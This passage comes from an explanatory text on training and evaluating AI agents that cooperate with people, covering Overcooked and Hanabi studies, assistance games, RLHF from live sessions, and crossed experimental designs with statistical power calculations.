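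The method estimates how a partner plays, and every partner type it knows comes from the same game with the same rewards. The agent could respond to an unfamiliar goal only if a partner with that goal played like one of the known types.

Zhang and colleagues varied the kitchens as well as the partners. They trained six partner agents by self-play across randomly generated kitchens and kept early, middle and late versions of each. The final agent practised with these partners in equally varied kitchens. It also had to predict the next state of the game, which is hard without anticipating the partner's actions.

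In the trial with 73 people, the new agent scored significantly higher than the other five, although it had never trained in either of the two test kitchens and four of the others had trained specifically for them. Participants rated it the most adaptable and the least frustrating.

The agent seems to take its partner's skill into account. In one situation, it holds an onion near a pot that contains one onion, while a pot farther away contains two. With a well-trained partner, it usually puts the onion in the nearer pot and leaves the farther one to its partner. With a poorly trained partner, it tends to walk to the farther pot and complete that soup itself.

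The variety of the partners alone can't explain the agent's success. Zhang and colleagues' group of training partners scored 0.30 on a measure of how much partners disagree about what to do, slightly below the Fictitious Co-Play group at 0.31 and well below the most varied group at 0.43. Varied surroundings probably helped, but they weren't enough by themselves either. In a simpler foraging game, an agent trained by self-play in many layouts earned only about half as much as the new agent when both the partner and the layout were unfamiliar. In simulation, the agents also did worse without the prediction task.

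Neither trial included an agent trained with human recordings, so they do not show whether such recordings would have improved the result further.

### Learning from sessions that include the agent

An agent can also learn from its own games with people. These games show the situations its mistakes lead to and how people act when it is their teammate, neither of which is in all-human data.

DeepMind took this approach with agents that follow spoken or written requests in a simulated house. The company first trained them to imitate pairs of people, one of whom set tasks for the other. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues then recorded people interacting with these agents. Human judges watched the recordings and marked when an agent moved closer to or further from doing what the person had asked.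 The researchers fitted a reward model to these marks and trained the agents to score well on it. The new agents did better on all the researchers' measures, including people's judgements in live sessions.

In the game CerealBar, two players move around a landscape to collect matching sets of cards. A leader plans and writes instructions, and a follower carries them out. In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, Suhr and Artzi (2023) began with a follower trained on games between people. People then led this follower and gave positive or negative feedback as they watched it move. Suhr and Artzi converted each signal into an immediate reward, retrained the follower and sent it back to play. Over thousands of interactions, the share of instructions it carried out correctly rose by 15.4 percentage points. The feedback was roughly as useful for training as the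 same amount of human demonstration data.

This resembles DAgger, except that people judge the agent's actions instead of supplying better ones. Judging is easier, so ordinary partners can do it while they play. But the recordings go out of date as the agent improves. People who learned to give very simple instructions to a clumsy follower may give harder tasks to a more capable one, so researchers have to keep collecting sessions.

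Feedback replaces the written payoff with a person's judgement of progress, so it can correct a wrong payoff only if that person knows the current goal and can see whether the team is approaching it. A player in the Aalto game could have judged nearby swaps, but not whether a move had helped a cluster on the far side of the network.

### Treating the partner's goal as unknown

The methods so far give the agent a fixed idea of what counts as success. In an assistance game, the agent starts out unsure of it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced this kind of game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A person and an agent share a reward R_θ, but only the person knows θ, which stands for the goal. The agent begins with a probability P(θ) for each possible goal and updates it as it watches the person:

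P(θ | actions) ∝ P(θ) · Πₜ p(aₜ | sₜ, θ),

where p(aₜ | sₜ, θ) is the probability that someone with goal θ would take action aₜ in situation sₜ. The agent then chooses whatever gives the highest expected reward, averaged over the goals that remain plausible.

Suppose the furniture team's employer now pays for either speed or care, and the agent initially assigns each a probability of one half. People paid for speed hurry in 80% of steps, and people paid for care hurry in 30%. If the person hurries three times in a row, the probability that speed is the goal rises to 0.8³/(0.8³ + 0.3³) = 0.95. An ordinary clone would keep mixing the two behaviours in the proportions found in the recordings.

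Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the recorded person acted as if alone. In an assistance game, the person knows that the agent is learning and can gain by making the goal obvious. Someone assembling furniture might start with the most distinctive part so that the agent can help sooner, even if another order would be quicker for a person working alone.

This method addresses payoff mismatch most directly, because the old goal is only one of several guesses and new evidence can overturn it. An Aalto agent that had considered both payoffs could have learned from people's acceptances which one applied. But the agent can't discover a goal that is missing from its list. It also needs a good model of how people with each goal behave. If researchers fit that model to all-human data and people act differently beside a machine, the agent may infer the wrong goal.

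Large tasks have too many possible goals to list. The Minecraft study by Laidlaw and colleagues had more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Their assistant, AssistanceZero, uses a neural network to predict what the person will do next and which of its own actions are likely to earn reward, and it searches ahead with these predictions before it acts. Each new house is in a sense a new payoff, because different blocks earn reward, but the general aim is still to build what the person has in mind.

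This assistant got higher ratings than the imitating one, which supports the design as a whole. But the imitator was a poor copy, so the ratings don't show how much of the advantage came from treating the goal as unknown.

*On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate in Populations of Socially Rational Agents* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2025) is a theoretical study of how many recordings an agent needs when its partners' goals are private. Two players repeat a game many times, and each has a type, hidden from the other, that determines their payoffs. In the paper's example, an experienced and an inexperienced surgeon each choose a fast, balanced or cautious approach. Each gets 7 if both are cautious. If both are fast, the experienced surgeon gets 4 and the inexperienced one gets 2. An experienced surgeon who mistakes a beginner for another expert may choose the fast approach and do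 badly.

The agent has recordings of the surgeons working with each other. Loftin and colleagues assume that these surgeons cooperate well even with colleagues they have just met, and that each one does nearly as well as the best fixed choice would have done in hindsight. The agent can't work out how to cooperate with a new surgeon from these assumptions alone, because different groups can satisfy them with different conventions. It has to learn this group's conventions from the recordings.

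The agent could imitate a surgeon for the whole series of operations, but it would need to know how a surgeon responds to every possible history. With three approaches for each player, ten operations can unfold in 9¹⁰ ways, or about 3.5 billion. Loftin and colleagues propose that the agent imitate a surgeon only until it has worked out its partner's type, then commit to a strategy that suits that type. If the imitation lasts two operations, there are 81 possible histories. The researchers prove that, under their assumptions, this method can need far fewer recordings than full imitation.

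Copying is useful in this plan only while the agent is still learning what its colleague wants, because it makes the agent behave as the colleague would expect. The proof covers partners who respond to what the agent does, but not people who cooperate less simply because they know it is a machine.

### Planning for a simulated group

Human data can also help train an agent that doesn't replace a player. In two DeepMind projects, researchers chose an objective for a whole group, fitted simulated people to recordings of human groups, trained an agent to reach the objective with the simulated people, and then tested it on new people.

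Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, used an investment game in which players with unequal amounts of money decided how much to put into a common fund. The fund grew and was then divided among the players. The researchers trained an agent to divide it in a way that would win the votes of simulated players. Real groups then played under the agent's rule and under rules that people had designed, and voted between them. The agent's rule won the majority of votes. It partly made up for the unequal starting amounts and gave little to players who contributed only a small share of their money.

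In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to recommend which members of a network should make or break connections. The members played for real money and chose in each round whether to pay to benefit their neighbours.

| Network | People | Sessions | Cooperation at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the agent's recommendations | 208 | 13 | 77.7% |
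| Fixed connections | 176 | 11 | 42.8% |

Earlier strategies separated uncooperative people from cooperative ones. The agent instead moved uncooperative people into small, highly cooperative neighbourhoods, where they tended to start cooperating. An agent that only copied how people choose connections would probably not have found this strategy, since people often cut ties with those who don't cooperate.

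These agents have no criterion mismatch of the usual kind, because the researchers train and judge them by the same stated objective. The researchers use the recordings only to predict how people will respond, so the agents don't inherit a goal from them. But by Lucas's argument, simulated players fitted under the old rules for dividing money or making connections may respond differently from real people under the new ones, so sessions with new people are indispensable. In both projects the trained agent still worked with new people, so the simulated players were accurate enough for the changes these agents made.

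The researchers still have to choose the right objective. A rule that wins a majority can leave a minority badly off, and a high rate of cooperation does not show whether people were content with being moved around the network. Writing the objective down doesn't settle these questions, but it lets people see and change what the agent is working towards without making new recordings.

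## Tests that separate the causes

Suppose an all-human team scores 18 points under the current payoff, and a team with fitted agents scores 13. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the loss comes from an outdated goal, the difference between copying and helping, gaps in the recordings, or people's reactions to a machine. Each cause would need a different fix, so experimenters can change one thing at a time and see what raises the score.

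### Crossing the two payoffs

To isolate the effect of the goal, researchers can fit one set of agents to all-human games under the old payoff and another to all-human games under the new payoff, using the same type of model for both. People then play with each set under each payoff, which gives four hybrid conditions. All-human teams play under both payoffs as a control. The scores in this table are invented.

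| Team | Old payoff in force | New payoff in force |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 17 | 18 |
| People with agents fitted under the old payoff | 15 | 13 |
| People with agents fitted under the new payoff | 12 | 16 |

Under the new payoff, the hybrid team loses 5 points with the old agents and 2 with the refitted ones. The payoff used to fit the agents therefore accounts for 3 of the 5 lost points, and the other 2 need another explanation.

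Payoff mismatch predicts that each set of agents outscores the other under its own payoff, so the test needs the old-payoff column as well as the new one. If the refitted agents had scored 18 under the old payoff instead of 12, they would simply be better players, perhaps because their recordings came from more skilled people. Their 3-point lead under the new payoff would then be weak evidence about goals. Only scores in the same column are comparable, because a point may be easier to earn under one payoff than under the other.

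Even a clear reversal would not fully isolate the effect of the goal. People reach different positions under different payoffs, so the refitted agents have also seen more of the positions that the new team reaches. Starting all the recorded games from the same wide range of positions would reduce this problem.

Further conditions could help to explain the remaining 2 points.

| Change to the refitted agents | What a higher score would suggest |
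|---|---|
| Train them for the joint score, with a model of people under the new payoff as their partner | They had copied people where another action would have helped more |
| Add recordings of hybrid games to their data | The all-human recordings lacked situations that mixed teams reach |

Each change needs its own control. Adding recordings of hybrid games changes the amount of training data as well as the kind, so another set of agents should get the same number of extra all-human games. An agent trained for the score gets far more practice than a clone, so part of its gain may come from general skill at the game. To measure the effect of believing that a teammate is an agent, experimenters can put people in the agents' seats and tell half of the teams that those players are agents.

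### The missing conditions in the Aalto game

The Aalto experiment tested only one of the four hybrid conditions, in which agents fitted under the collective payoff joined teams that played for points. Researchers could add the most important missing condition by fitting the same eight coefficients to all-human games under the points payoff, then repeating setups B and C with both the original and the new agents.

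The four existing all-human games for points are too few for this, and they differ from the 2017 games in more than the payoff. Researchers would need new recordings under both payoffs, with everything else the same. The recorded people should not play in the later tests, because an agent might do well with the people it copied. The hand-written stability rule was chosen for the old game, so researchers should either remove it from both sets of agents or choose it again for each set.

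If the refitted agents did no better, the old goal could still be the cause of the failure. The fitted formula cannot represent extra caution at a cluster size of exactly six, so refitting it might not adapt the agents to the new payoff. Fitting a second, more flexible model under both payoffs would help to test this.

The order of play is easy to vary. In each session, 30 people could play all-human games and also split into two teams of 15 for the hybrid games. One team would play with the old agents first and the other with the refitted agents first. Three sessions would cover all six possible orders if the all-human games came first in one session, second in another and last in the third. With three games in each condition, each person would play nine games, as many as people played in four hours in 2017.

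### Counting games instead of players

Thirty players who finish a game together do not provide thirty independent scores. One bad swap can lower the score of a whole colour, and a joint score is the same for everyone. If k games have m players each, and ρ is the correlation between the scores of players in the same game, the effective number of observations is

km / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Five hybrid games with 15 people each produce 75 individual scores. If scores within a game have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, the 75 scores carry about as much information as 9 independent observations. If everyone in a game gets the same score (ρ = 1), they carry as much as 5. The unit of analysis is therefore the game, not the player. If the same group of people plays several games together, the games are not independent either, and the safest unit is that group.

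The choice of unit can greatly affect the uncertainty of an estimate. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) studied 9,017 card plays from 425 two-player games of Hanabi. People's plays failed 26 percentage points less often than expected from the literal content of the hints. When the researchers treated games as independent, the 95% interval was 25.3 to 27.0. But many of the games came from the same 95 pairs of players, and treating pairs as the unit made the interval about two and a half times as wide, from 24.1 to 28.3.

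In the invented example, suppose the average scores of different groups have a standard deviation of 3 points. An experiment with separate groups for each set of agents would need about 17 groups per condition, or 510 people with 15 in each hybrid team, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between the sets at the 5% significance level. About 10 groups are enough if every group plays with both sets of agents and the difference between its two scores also has a standard deviation of 3 points. Six of the sessions described above would supply 12 groups from 180 people, with each order used twice. Six more sessions would cover the old payoff. More games per group would make each group's average more precise, but they would not replace additional groups.

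### Human proxies as judges

Researchers often test agents with a human proxy instead of recruiting hundreds of people. But unlike a person, a proxy can't lose trust in the agent, take over its work or learn its habits.

A proxy fitted under the old payoff can also make a test of payoff mismatch misleading. An agent that learned the same old behavior may work well with this proxy but poorly with people who have read the new rules. A crossed design with proxies would need a separate proxy for each payoff, and testing how people adapt would still require real people.

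Some proxies also have faults that people lack. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) notes that clones fitted to limited human data can favour one dominant action and sometimes stall. Further training can make a proxy more reliable, as it did for the Hanabi proxies in the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. But this training rewards good play as well as human-like play, so it may also remove mistakes that people make.

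A clone may miss rare human habits even if it copies common ones well. Fukushima and Puphal trained a clone on 1,700 of the games released with the Hanabi challenge. They measured conventions with the difference

Δ = average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate,

where the prediction for each play uses only the literal hints and the visible cards. A large Δ suggests that players understood more than the hints literally stated.

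The clone learned the most common convention, playing the newest card immediately after a colour hint touches it. Its Δ for this convention was 60 percentage points, slightly above the 57 for a strong trained agent. But people also use hints that point to a card other than the one they touch. For colour hints of this kind, people in the released games had a Δ of 49 points, while the clone had −6, close to what literal play would give. These plays make up only about 1% of the data.

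The clone of human play scored zero in every game with copies of itself, so Fukushima and Puphal tested it with the trained agent instead. That agent makes little use of indirect hints, so the clone may have responded to hints that its partner wasn't giving, and the result may exaggerate what the clone would miss with people. But a clone of the trained agent, built from the same amount of data and tested with the same partner, kept most of that agent's conventions. Clones of the trained agent also improved with more data, so the challenge's own proxies, which were fitted to far more games, may have kept more of the rare human conventions.

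Studies that test the same agents with synthetic partners and with people give mixed results. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) points out that researchers rarely test directly how well agent rankings with synthetic partners predict results with people. It describes a planned test in which 100 participants will play alone and with four types of agent.

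In several studies, the agent that did best with the proxy also did best with people. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with partners that had learned to avoid certain situations and so found unusual ways of working. It scored highest in all five Overcooked kitchens, both with a proxy and with 40 people. Each person played 35 one-minute games in a balanced order without knowing which agent they had. The agent that Zhang and colleagues trained across many kitchens also came first with both kinds of partner.

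Ahmad and colleagues' new agent outscored a rival in all five kitchens they tested, both with a proxy and with 19 people. Its score rose from 113 with the proxy to 198 with people in Asymmetric Advantages, but fell from 106 to 60 in Coordination Ring. A difference in game length could not explain both changes, because it would have moved both scores in the same direction.

*Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents that had trained with many simulated partners, and the order of the agents changed. COLE is another method that trains agents this way. The table shows average scores in two kitchens.

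| Agent | Counter Circuit, proxy | Counter Circuit, people | Forced Coordination, proxy | Forced Coordination, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 100 | 76 | 200 | 57 |
| Maximum Entropy Population | 140 | 50 | 180 | 44 |
| Hidden-Utility Self-Play | 160 | 41 | 180 | 61 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 100 | 23 | 120 | 35 |

In Counter Circuit, Hidden-Utility Self-Play had the highest score with the proxy but came third with people, while COLE rose from joint last to first. The researchers tested 36 people and gave no margins of error for these averages, so chance may explain some of the changes in rank. Most participants had never played the game before, which probably lowered the scores with people.

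These results suggest that a proxy can identify an agent that is much better than its rivals, but ranks the others less reliably. Proxies and people may agree even on the best agent less often than published results suggest, because that agent is usually the researchers' own, and a method that won with a proxy but failed with people would be harder to publish.

### When people do the agent's share

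A joint score can look good because people make up for an unhelpful agent. Suppose one person alone delivers five soups, two people deliver six, and a person with an agent delivers five. The hybrid team is only one soup behind the human pair, but the agent has added nothing. Without the solo score, an experimenter might think the agent was nearly as useful as a second person.

Biswas and colleagues measure cooperation from the players' actions. They describe each action by its preconditions, which must be true before a player can take it, and its effects, which become true afterwards. Two actions by different players are interdependent if

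effects(giver's action) ⊆ preconditions(receiver's later action).

For example, if one player puts an onion on a counter and the other picks it up, the first action makes the second possible. The researchers count this as constructive only if the onion ends up in a soup and the players did not just pass it back and forth. They also count how often one player offers something that the other never uses.

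In Forced Coordination, where neither player can make a soup alone, human-agent teams averaged between 7 and 12 constructive handovers. In Counter Circuit, where handing onions over the counter is faster but optional, they averaged between 1 and 2. The agents left 70% to 98% of what people offered them unused in Counter Circuit, compared with 37% to 41% in Forced Coordination.

The number of constructive handovers had a correlation of 0.81 with the joint score in Forced Coordination, as expected in a kitchen where every soup depends on handovers. The correlation was only 0.19 in Counter Circuit, which shows that the joint score is a poor guide to this kind of cooperation when players can also work separately.

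A test with a scripted partner gives clearer evidence that people were compensating for the agents. The partner put onions on the counter in Counter Circuit and relied on the agent to cook them and serve the soup. Hidden-Utility Self-Play and Fictitious Co-Play used none of these onions, and their teams scored zero. With people in the same kitchen, the teams scored 41 and 23 respectively, presumably because people stopped waiting and made soups another way.

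A team can work well with few handovers. Two cooks may do best by using separate pots and keeping out of each other's way, but the measure does not count this in their favor. The agents in this study also learned by practice instead of from human recordings, so the results bear more on the joint score as a measure than on the faults of clones.

In preliminary training runs, Biswas and colleagues added a reward for constructive handovers. The agents made more of them, and the task score stayed about the same. But once an agent is trained to make constructive handovers, making many of them is weaker evidence that it will respond well to a new partner.

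### Teams with more than one person

Most tests pair one person with one agent. In a larger team, an agent can also disturb the way people work with each other, and there are more ways to misunderstand who will do what. Two players choosing at random between two destinations pick different ones half the time, but four players choosing at random among four destinations all pick different ones only 9% of the time.

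Kang and colleagues tested this problem in a game where four agents had to spread out to four destinations. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 990 with copies of themselves but 77 with agents from separate training runs. Agents trained with the state-blocking method scored 957 with partners from separate runs, so the difficulty was avoidable. No people took part in this test.

In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) tested teams of two people and one agent as well as teams of one person and one agent. Ten participants each played Overcooked with one agent, and another twenty played in pairs with one agent. The researchers compared three agents, including their own, which had learned to recognise which of its training teams the current team resembled and to steer the current team towards the habits of the better training teams. They randomised the order of the agents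 but kept the order of the three kitchens fixed.

In the two-player games, the new agent significantly outscored both rivals only in Pipeline, a kitchen where players must pass ingredients along a chain (251, against 217 and 174). In the three-player games, it did so only in Forced Coordination, where it scored 479, against 435 and 423 (p = 0.035 for each comparison). The analysis correctly treated each pair of people as one observation, so the three-player result rests on ten observations from twenty people.

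In simulation, the new agent's advantage was clearest in Pipeline for both team sizes. The later results matched this for teams of one person and one agent, but not for teams of two people and one agent. With so few teams, the missing advantage in the larger Pipeline teams may be due to chance.

The game also waited for everyone to choose an action before moving on, so slow reactions did less harm than they would in real time. Every team included an agent, so the study compares agents with each other but can't show whether three people would have done better. A test of whether an agent disturbs human teamwork would need teams of three people as a control, with a separate count of how often the people help each other.
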